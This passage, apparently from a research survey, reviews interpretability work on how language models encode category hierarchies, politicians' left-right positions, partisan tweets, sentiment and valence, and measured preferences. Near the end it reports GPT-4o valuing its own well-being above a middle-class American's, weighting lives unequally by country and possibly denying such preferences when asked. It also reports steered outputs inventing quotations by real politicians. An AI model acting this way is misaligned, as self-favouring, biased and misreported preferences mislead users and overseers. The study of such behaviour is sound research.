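For example, suppose a toy model represents only three types of politician, and all words for a given type have the same rescaled output vector. The words for physicists differ from the words for politicians in other coordinates.

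| Category | Vector | Dot product with "politician" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politician | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Senator | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Governor | (0, 3, 0) | 3 |
| Mayor | (0, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Physicist | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Adding the politician vector, (1, 1, 1), to the hidden state raises the score of every senator, governor and mayor by 3, so the odds between them stay the same. The step from politician to senator, (2, −1, −1), is perpendicular to the politician vector because their dot product is zero. The three types are the corners of an equilateral triangle with "politician" at its center. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) listed other pairs that should be perpendicular when they presented the work at a conference, including successive steps down a hierarchy, such as from organism to animal and from animal to mammal.

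Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. The steps from parent to child were nearly perpendicular to the parent, as predicted. But the method works only on words that are single tokens, which rules out most names.

The theory also doesn't apply directly to parts and members, because it defines a subcategory as a set of words contained in a larger set. Every word for a senator is a word for a politician, but "Audi" is not a word for a type of Volkswagen Group, and "France" is not a word for a type of NATO. Membership can be turned into a category, such as "NATO member", which fits inside "country". But "NATO member" and "EU member" can't be two corners of one simplex, because the theory gives every word a dot product of zero with the categories it doesn't belong to, and France belongs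 to both.

### What the right angles show

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a right angle may mean little. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argued that random concepts produce the same geometry. Park replied on the forum LessWrong, agreeing that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and describing new ones.

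With randomly chosen parents, the steps were not perpendicular to the parent, so the number of dimensions can't explain the result. A second baseline shuffled the output vectors among words but kept each child set inside its parent set. One child might be {dog, sandwich, running} and its parent the same three words plus {France, scientist, diamond}. These meaningless hierarchies still produced right angles.

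A simplified example shows how this can happen. Six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The parent vector is the average of all six, and the child vector is the average of some of them. The child's dot product with the parent is 1/6, and so is the parent's dot product with itself. The parent's dot product with the child vector minus the parent vector is therefore 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, whatever the words mean.

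To remove this effect, Park estimated the vectors for parent and child from separately chosen words. The right angles then disappeared in the shuffled hierarchies but remained in the real ones, which is good evidence that related meanings contribute to the geometry. The same effect can arise with entities. If someone represents "European states" and "states" by averaging over overlapping lists of countries, the overlap alone can produce a right angle.

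### Hierarchy from words that appear together

The geometry might not need any special mechanism for representing hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They score each pair of words i and j as

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of their occurring close together. A pair that appears together twice as often as expected by chance scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. In real text, the average score falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet.

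Suppose "senator", "governor", "physicist" and "chemist" each score 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their field and 0.2 with each word in the other field. The principal components of these scores, the patterns that account for most of the variation, are as follows.

| Senator | Governor | Physicist | Chemist | Strength (eigenvalue) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
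| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

One component is common to all four words. The strongest of the others separates politicians from scientists, and weaker ones separate the words within each field. Nava and Wyart prove that a regular tree with two branches at each fork gives this order, from coarse groups to fine ones, if the scores are positive and fall with distance.

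They tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. It held much better than chance in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. They then repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors computed purely from their formula. Even without noise, the steps from parent to child were nearly but not exactly perpendicular to the parent.

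Nearly right angles in Gemma therefore fit both accounts. The predictions that could separate them are these:

- *Word vectors:* Park and colleagues derive the geometry from how a vector should affect a model's predictions. If co-occurrence is enough, simple word vectors should have the same geometry, and they do.
- *Order:* Co-occurrence predicts that coarse groups separate before fine ones, which the theory of Park and colleagues doesn't require. The tests found this order.
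- *Exactness:* A perfect category vector requires exact right angles, while co-occurrence gives approximate ones. Measurements are probably too noisy to decide this.
- *Isolation:* Adding a category vector should leave the odds between its members unchanged if Park and colleagues are right. Co-occurrence alone doesn't guarantee this.

So far, the evidence favors co-occurrence as the origin of the geometry. Models may still use the geometry, since Nava and Wyart ran no interventions that could rule this out. Their theory also describes word2vec rather than language model training, and it leaves out words with several meanings. Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation that needs no hierarchy. In their simplified model of next-token prediction, ordinary training can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular.

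Hidden states may also contain structure that co-occurrence doesn't explain. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models and found that the models arrange ordinary concepts in similar ways. They report that co-occurrence statistics can't fully account for this similarity, which collapsed when they scrambled the surrounding text. They also found that a change of context moves different concepts in different directions. A model might therefore arrange the same group of countries differently when reading about trade than when reading about defense, though the study covered common words rather than names.

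Under the co-occurrence account, Audi and Volkswagen should have similar vectors because articles mention them together, whether or not the model has learned that Volkswagen owns Audi. Coca-Cola and Pepsi should have similar vectors for the same reason, although they are rivals.

### Named people, firms and places

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchies of real names in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For example, Babe Ruth is a baseball player and so an athlete, Toyota is an automotive company and so a company, and Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. They used only examples that the model could classify correctly in a multiple-choice question.

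For each type of entity and each level of the hierarchy, the researchers fitted an LRE (a linear map from subject to answer) and inverted it to get a direction for each group, such as "part of Germany". They then assigned each entity to the group whose direction had the largest dot product with the entity's hidden state. They also subtracted the direction for the entity's own group from the hidden state, added the direction for another group, and checked whether the new group became more likely than the old one. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, such as fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

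| Entity and relation | Right group, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful edits, Llama 3.1 8B | Right group, Qwen3 14B | Successful edits, Qwen3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, by kind | 89% | 64% | 82% | 28% |
| Organizations, by kind | 93% | 57% | 85% | 58% |
| Places, by part | 68% | 68% | 74% | 53% |

Linear maps can recover what kind of person or firm a name refers to. The scores are probably a little high, because Sakata and colleagues chose the best-scoring layers. The information is easier to read than to change. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit made the model identify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but the model still identified LeBron James as a basketball player after an edit meant to change his sport to tennis. The gap between reading and changing is widest for people in Qwen3 14B, which may use a different, perhaps nonlinear, encoding of occupation when it answers.

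The method's answers at different levels of a hierarchy don't always agree. For the Chinese city of Leping, it gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region, although India is in Southern Asia. It correctly classified The New York Times Company as a company, but as one that makes consumer goods rather than a media company. The method uses a separate map for each level, so these mistakes don't show that the model's internal representations contradict each other.

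Directions fitted on one type of entity often still identified the right group for another type, but edits based on them worked much less well, and almost never for some pairs of types. The experiment can't establish that models encode kinds and parts differently, because all the places were parts of their groups, while all the people and firms were grouped by kind. The difference could be due to the type of entity rather than the relation. Comparing firms grouped by industry with firms grouped by parent company would separate these explanations.

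Sakata and colleagues also conclude that hierarchies have a similar overall shape for every type of entity. On a measure of difference in shape, two hierarchies differed by 1.88 on average, while a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text differed by 4.87. Some of this gap could come from the method, because they obtained the hierarchies' vectors through fitted maps but took the nouns' hidden states directly.

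### Regions are not alliances

The directions for places clustered by continent, with African groups near one another, as were Asian groups. The hierarchy came from the United Nations' division of the world into regions and gave each place a single parent, so it contained no alliances and couldn't represent overlapping ones. A cluster of European states would therefore not be evidence that the model represents the European Union or NATO.

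A probe that seems to detect alliance membership may only be detecting geography. NATO has 32 members, of which 29 are in Europe by the UN's classification; the others are the United States, Canada and Turkey. Of the UN's 193 member states, 43 are European. A probe that labeled every European state a NATO member would miss three members and wrongly include 14 other states, but it would still classify 176 of the 193 correctly, or 91%. A similar objection is that a probe for latitude may only have learned which country a place is in.

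A better test would check whether the probe separates Austria, Ireland and Switzerland from their NATO neighbors, and whether it classifies Canada and Turkey as members. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so most text about them describes them as non-members. If a model's output is correct about their membership but a probe groups them with Austria, the activations at their names may reflect their longer history outside NATO.

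The evidence on companies is similarly indirect. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) included links from companies to their chief executives and headquarters, but these aren't ownership ties. One example gives Detroit as Cadillac's headquarters. Cadillac's parent, General Motors, is also based there, so a correct answer can't show whether the model used the ownership link. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), on how irrelevant context misleads models, included statements of the form "[X] is owned by [Y]". A correct answer to such a prompt would show that a model can recall an owner, but not that its internal representations of a subsidiary and its parent are related.

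None of these experiments directly tests how hidden states encode party membership, corporate ownership or alliances, although others may have. Members of a party tend to hold similar political positions, so a probe trained to separate Democrats from Republicans may learn left-right position instead of party.

### Does a property spread to affiliates?

If a model represents which firms own which, an unusual response to one firm might extend to its subsidiaries. The closest evidence concerns how changing one property of a word affects its other properties. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, and steered the model's internal representations of 360 common words along them. Steering a word towards "beautiful" also changed how the model rated it on other scales,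 and the effect was larger when the two scales had more similar directions.

The spillover was weaker in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale. Steering a model's representation of a state along a direction for "dangerous" should therefore also change related judgments about that state. The experiment doesn't show whether judgments about the state's allies would change, because Kozlowski and Boutyline altered the representation of the same word that the model then rated.

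A property can also seem to spread from one firm to related firms when the detector has only picked up what the firms have in common. In the toy example below, the numbers show, in order, whether a firm is a carmaker, whether it is part of the Volkswagen Group, and whether it is Audi, Porsche or BMW.

| Firm | State | Score on Audi's whole vector | Score on the number for Audi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
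| Audi | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Porsche | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| BMW | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

A detector built from Audi's whole vector gives Porsche a higher score than BMW because Audi and Porsche share an owner in this example. A detector for only what is specific to Audi finds nothing in either Porsche or BMW, so the higher score doesn't mean that information about Audi has spread through the group. In a real model, the higher score could equally come from articles that mention Audi and Porsche together.

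Steering Audi's state in one prompt can't test for spread either, because the change disappears when the run ends. The experimenter would have to train the model further on a new property of Audi, then ask about Porsche in prompts that don't mention Audi. BMW would be a useful control because it is also a German carmaker that articles often mention alongside Audi. If the property spread equally to Porsche and BMW, the likely cause would be similarity between carmakers rather than ownership.

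Firms that have changed owners would allow a stricter test. Ford sold Volvo Cars to the Chinese company Geely in 2010, and plenty of text connects Volvo with each owner. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on a new property of Geely and another copy on the same property of Ford. If the model tracks current ownership, the copy trained on Geely should attribute the property to Volvo more strongly than the copy trained on Ford.

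## Do models place politicians and parties on a left-right line?

Political scientists often place politicians on a single line from left to right. The standard measure for the US Congress is *DW-NOMINATE*, which places members close together if they often vote the same way. Its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). If a language model has learned politicians' positions on this line, a linear probe might recover these scores from the model's internal activity as it processes their names.

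Studies of political ideology in language models measure three different things, however.

| What the study measures | What the model reads | What counts as correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named politician's position | A name, such as "Elizabeth Warren" | The politician's voting record |
| The partisan style of a text | A tweet without its author's name | The author's party |
| The model's own leaning | A policy question | Nothing, since the answer is itself the measurement |

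A model could place every senator correctly on a left-right line and still give balanced answers about abortion. It could also recognize the style of a Republican tweet without representing any information about its author.

### Members of Congress

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether models encode the positions of named politicians. They used three chat models from 2023, each with about seven billion weights: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna (a version of Llama 2 further trained on conversations). Their sample was the 552 people with a score for the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including the president.

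For each politician, they asked the model to generate a statement by that person and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of all 1,024 attention heads at that point and fitted a separate ridge-regression probe to each head. They trained the probes on half the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual scores.

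| Model | Best head, linear probe | Best head, nonlinear probe | Average of 32 best heads | Same 32 heads on news outlets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, which can arise by chance when one picks the best of 1,024 heads.

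These correlations are high, but much of the success could come from party alone, because nearly every Democrat in this Congress is to the left of nearly every Republican. Suppose two parties of equal size don't overlap at all, and a probe separates them perfectly. The overall rank correlation is then

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

where r is the average rank correlation within the parties. A probe that ordered each party's members at random (r = 0) would still score 0.75, and one that got the order exactly backwards would score 0.5. A score of 0.85 corresponds to r = 0.4. The models therefore seem to encode something finer than party, but the order within each party may be quite rough. A politician whom the probe misplaces within a party is not necessarily one the model treats specially.

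The last column of the table is better evidence for a general left-right direction. Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to the names of 400 news outlets and compared the results with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose panels each include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so the probes can't have learned the outlets' scores from voting records. The scores might still reflect how closely the training text associates each outlet with one party.

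Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on Congress with Llama 2 and two newer models. The best attention head scored 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.881 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.833 in Qwen2.5 7B. When Nourji asked the models to reverse the letters of each politician's name, a task unrelated to politics, the scores were still 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692.

So these models apparently compute something about a politician's allegiance whenever they read the name, much as Llama 2 does with a place's location. But the scores are close to the 0.75 that party alone would give, and names contain clues to party. For example, most women in that Congress were Democrats, so a probe could beat chance using first names alone. Testing the probes on invented names would show how much these clues contribute to the scores.

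### Beyond two parties

Nourji also tested the models on 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. Political scientists had calculated the members' left-right scores from their votes, using a method similar to DW-NOMINATE. The best head scored only 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen2.5.

Probes for the US Congresses of the same period scored between 0.80 and 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap. Nourji suggests that English text mentions European members less often, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that left and right mean something different in Europe. The number of parties may also matter. A probe can score 0.75 in Congress just by sorting politicians into two camps, but in the European Parliament it has to put several groups in the right order.

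The heads that best predicted positions in Congress also tended to be the best for the European Parliament. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one ranking came from the letter-reversal task. Nourji interprets this as a partly shared structure for political ideology. A simpler possible explanation is that both political prompts end with "[name] said that" and so engage the same heads. Nourji also trained separate probes for the two legislatures, so a head could predict positions in both while encoding the two left-right lines in different directions. Applying the American probes to European politicians would be a stricter test of shared structure.

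A single line may also be too simple. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, a party usually described as far right that supports left-leaning economic policies. They collected about 10,000 political statements and divided them along four dimensions:

- *Economic:* equality or the market.
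- *Diplomatic:* a global or a national outlook.
- *Civil:* liberty or authority.
- *Society:* progress or tradition.

Although Hu and colleagues count pro-market statements as right-wing and statements in favor of civil liberty as left-wing, Llama 3 8B's internal states for the two overlapped. A probe trained only on "left" and "right" could easily confuse them. In eight open models, separate vectors for the four dimensions could classify new statements and steer what the models wrote. But the researchers derived these vectors from statements rather than names, so the results don't show that any model places the National Front on the left economically and on the right otherwise.

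### Partisan language in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to process 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. Tam then trained a probe at every layer to predict the party of each tweet's author from the hidden state at the last token.

Tam measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC was near 0.5 in the first layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.945 at layer 18 (0.935 on tweets left out of training). A simpler direction, from the model's average internal state for Democratic tweets to its average for Republican tweets, reached only 0.715 at the same layer.

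This gap doesn't show that partisanship occupies several dimensions, as Tam infers, because the more accurate probe also reads a single direction. In the toy example below, the first number in each state is a party signal (1 or −1) plus a topic signal (3 or −3), and the second is the topic signal alone.

| Tweet | State | Score from difference of means | Score from probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
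| Republican on taxes | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| Republican on health | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| Democrat on taxes | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| Democrat on health | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The party averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means uses only the first number. It ranks the Republican tweet higher in three of the four possible pairs, an AUC of 0.75. The probe subtracts the second number from the first, which removes the effect of topic, and ranks all four pairs correctly. The difference of means can therefore do badly even when party lies along one direction.

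When Tam asked the model directly for the party of a tweet's author, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam points out that many tweets contain no partisan clue, such as Senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" every December, but these tweets can't explain all the errors. If the model guessed on them and got all the others right, they would have to make up 71% of the total. A probe can only rank two such tweets at random, so with that many its AUC could be no higher than about 0.75.

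The model may therefore contain information that it doesn't use in its answer, or the probe may rely on clues that the model doesn't connect with party. Tam doesn't describe keeping each member's tweets entirely in one set, training or test, so the probe could have learned to recognize some members by their habitual phrases.

Tam also trained an SAE to see what the direction consists of. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting party, five had a recognizable partisan theme. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. These features reflect what people talk about and how they talk about it, which can differ from how they vote. A conservative Republican who criticizes a Republican president may score as a Democrat on this measure.

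### What steering changes

Kim and colleagues used their probe directions to steer the three models while the models wrote about nine issues, such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the 1,134 resulting texts. On a sample of 21, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither. When the researchers steered the largest number of attention heads they tested, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science.

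A direction found from politicians' names can therefore change how a model writes about policies, even in a text that names no politician. This result connects the first two rows of the opening table, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to predict what Elizabeth Warren would say.

Tam steered Llama 3.1 on 150 prompts, using the direction derived from the tweets. For the prompt "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for a fairer health system, while steering right produced an invented quotation from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks that included the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers". Other outputs attributed invented quotations to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. The model apparently links this direction to particular people as well as to opinions. This is some evidence that the style of a text and the allegiance of a named person share part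 of their representation.

Steering did not always have the expected effect. When steered to the right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare and called packing the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump". Tam gives examples rather than a success rate for the 150 prompts, so it's hard to tell how common such exceptions are.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested whether the direction that Kim and colleagues found affects other tasks. Zhang steered Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as they did the following:

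- *Judging bias:* The models labelled 240 statements as liberal, conservative or neutral. Steering Llama 2 left made it call more statements conservative, as if its own position had moved. Qwen2.5 mostly did the same, while Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite.
- *Simulating a vote:* The models said whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The simulated liberal almost always chose Biden. For the conservative, steering right raised support for Trump in Llama 3.1 but for Biden in Llama 2, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed.
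- *Removing bias:* Llama 2 rewrote the statements in neutral language. Steering left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while steering right moved the text towards conservative views but often made it less coherent.

Zhang concludes that voting behavior may depend on a partly separate representation. A simpler explanation is that the prompts already state whether the voter is liberal or conservative, and that word may determine the answer regardless of steering. The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Directions that predict the same scores can have opposite steering effects in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so we can't infer the effect of steering along a direction from how well it predicts scores.

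### What remains after ablation

If partisanship lay along one direction, removing that direction should make the model's text neutral. In Tam's experiment, this worked for only some prompts. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with plain biographical facts, but it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". It also generated a claim that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis.

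Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean. The model may have a general left-leaning tendency spread across its weights, other directions may also encode partisanship, or later layers may restore what the ablation removed. The first explanation fits these examples poorly, because the Medicare answer leans right.

Zero may also not be the neutral point on this direction. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the Instruct model with its base model on 84 prompts, some about politics and others about subjects such as cooking a steak. The Instruct model's states on these prompts had an average score of 0.169 along the tweet direction, higher than the Republican tweets' average of 0.080, yet its answers were balanced. Setting the score to zero would therefore move a typical state away from its usual value rather than towards neutrality.

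Tam traced part of this offset to an SAE feature for numbered lists and formal language, which was more common in Republicans' tweets. The largest part, 0.114, comes from the SAE's constant term. Tam says this term reflects where congressional tweets fall on the scale. But the average tweet must lie between the Democratic mean of −0.086 and the Republican mean of 0.080, so a constant of 0.114 can't simply be that average.

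### Does alignment training remove partisanship?

Tam mainly asked how alignment training, the step from the base model to the Instruct model, affects partisan structure. Scores on the 84 prompts ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model. In the base model, the lowest score was for a prompt about the American Civil Liberties Union and the highest for one about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Tam warns against reading this as a left-right order of organizations because the direction comes from the Instruct model.

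Five SAE features with clear political content were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Tam then steered both models with one feature at a time. When steered with a feature for attacks on the Biden administration, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan directions in place but stops them from affecting the output.

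The outputs suggest that prompt format also matters, because some of the Instruct model's neutrality may depend on whether it treats the prompt as a question to answer or a text to continue. In this study, the model answered "Medicare for All would" by describing the proposal. In the earlier study, it continued the sentence and took a side, even after ablation. The earlier study also shows that steering along the whole tweet direction can still change the model's output, so the connection between that direction and the output is at most partly cut.

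### The model's own leaning

A probe for politicians' positions is a poor guide to the model's own views. GPT-4o rated the statements that Kim and colleagues collected without steering as somewhat liberal on average. But when the models wrote other essays on the same issues, the probes' average scores were slightly conservative, from 0.05 in Vicuna to 0.14 in Mistral.

Most studies of a model's leaning use its answers instead. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) has models vote on bills as if they were members of the House, which places the models themselves on the same scale as real legislators. Other studies use questionnaires. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave seven Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions.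 Larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers, but every model's position differed significantly between languages. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were closer to the center in Turkish and Slovenian than in most other languages.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that prompt wording and answer format also shift the results, so differences between languages don't establish that a model holds one set of views in English and another in Turkish. The paper concluded that its analysis reveals no hidden internal ideology. Tam adds that a test with only "agree" and "disagree" leaves no room for a balanced answer. A model that would normally present both sides has to pick one, and its choice may be a poor predictor of what it writes elsewhere.

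A model's political leaning can also change without any change in what it knows about politicians. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that further training on one political topic shifts a model's stance on others. This result does not imply that the model also changes where it places a politician such as Elizabeth Warren on the left-right line.

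Gurgurov and colleagues could also steer answers in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish, using differences between the average outputs of attention heads for opposing positions. A difference of means can be useful for steering, then, although it was poor at detecting party in Tam's tweets. A left-right line shared across languages would require a direction found in one language to work in the others.

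Refusals and invalid answers make comparisons between languages even less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable answer 0.5% of the time in English but 29.3% in Russian and 27.0% in Spanish. The larger Aya model failed 0.7% of the time in English and 24.8% in Persian, while the Qwen3 models almost always answered. If a model gives no usable answer to most of the propositions on religion or sex in one language, its position in that language depends more on the other propositions. A fairer comparison would use only the propositions the model answered in both languages.

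## Do models represent some entities as good and others as bad?

A politician's place on a left-right line doesn't tell us whether a model represents that politician favorably. How positive or negative a representation is, researchers call its *valence*. Suppose a probe for valence gives a high score at the name "Angela Merkel". The score could mean three different things:

- *Context:* The surrounding text is favorable to her.
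- *Reputation:* The model has learned that many people admire her.
- *Preference:* The model tends to choose in her favor, for example when it has to decide which of two people gets help.

A model could process a hostile article about Merkel and contain the information that she was popular, yet show no preference for or against her in its choices. "Preference" here means only a pattern in choices and implies nothing about feelings.

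### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They filled a short film review template with adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible" and recorded the hidden state at the adjective. Five methods of finding the direction, including a difference of means, gave similar results, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 in GPT-2's first layer.

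The direction tracks more than single words. In "Don't doubt it", the state on "doubt" starts out negative and turns positive in later layers.

The ablation test used real film reviews that contained commas and that Pythia-2.8b already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62% (guessing would give 50%), while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model had evidently gathered the sentiment of earlier words there.

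A model can also gather information about a person at that person's name. In one task, Pythia-2.8b was given a text saying that John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both were invited to a gala. It then had to complete "John feels very". Some attention heads moved information from the comma after "John hates parties," to the later mention of John, and other heads read it from that mention. When the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement, the periods ending the statements mattered 15% more to the answer than the statements themselves. With no inserted text, the periods mattered only 29% as much as the statements.

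The model's representation of a name late in an article can therefore summarize sentiment from much earlier in the text. This sentiment depends on context, so "John" would have a different valence in another story. It also reflects how John feels about parties rather than whether John is good. Tigges and colleagues measured these summaries in more detail at punctuation than at names.

### Newer valence and emotion directions

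In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a valence direction without labeling any text as positive or negative. Radwan averaged a model's internal states over about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction at every layer and token lowered accuracy on film reviews by very different amounts.

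| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% |

Removing random directions lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average. But a hidden state usually has only a small component along a random direction, so removing that direction changes the state less than removing one along which it has a large component.

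Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared removing the space spanned by eight emotion directions with removing a random space, matching the size of the two changes. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing a random space. On film reviews, the differences were even smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Yet probes given only the eight emotion scores classified 89% and 91% of tweets correctly.

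The information was easy to read, but changing it had little specific effect. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Qwen2.5 experiment changed only one layer and later layers could have recovered the sentiment from elsewhere.

Good and bad news may also affect different layers. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) patched states from sentences with good or bad news, such as acceptance or rejection by a PhD program, into a neutral sentence about the same program. In three small models, the largest effect came 53% to 66% of the way through the layers for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news. The paper identifies that layer by the maximum change in a positivity score. If this means the signed change, the method would select the layer where bad news lowers the score least, and the early peak for bad news could be an artifact.

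### Acting on a valence that the text doesn't reveal

In these experiments, models judge or respond to a text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tests whether an internal valence can affect a later choice when nothing in the text reveals it. Berg and Kaiser gave seven open models (8 to 32 billion weights) two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".

1. Without steering, the model wrote six short passages about each zone.
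2. The model processed the same text again. This time, the researchers steered it along a valence direction, but only during the passages about one zone.
3. They switched the steering off and asked in which zone the model would continue.

The words were the same in every condition. Only the keys and values stored for earlier tokens differed, which later tokens access through attention. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid. In all seven models, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions when the results from both questions were combined.

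The model attached the valence mostly to the zone rather than to its visitor. Steering moved the model's own choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. It also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone. A model can thus attach a value to a named thing and act on it later, though the zone names had no reputation that might have outweighed the injected value.

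Chat training seems to strengthen this effect. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was small in the base model and emerged mainly during *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The valence direction barely changed, so a base model may contain a similar valence that doesn't affect its behavior.

Berg and Kaiser also cite Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a linear representation of preference that could control choices between pairs of options.

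### Choices between people and between countries

The best-known study of models' preferences about named entities is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They described two outcomes to a model, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times and presented the options in both orders. The main experiments covered 500 outcomes and 23 models, including GPT-4o.

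They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. In their version, the utility varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and rarely went in circles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

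To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Among lives in Pakistan, China and the United States, it valued those in Pakistan most and those in the United States least. In a similar comparison, it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country over those from another.

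These exchange rates are easy to misread. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, and the second is higher by d, one life in the second country equals e^(d/a) lives in the first. The two cases below give the same rate, assuming every utility has a variance of 1.

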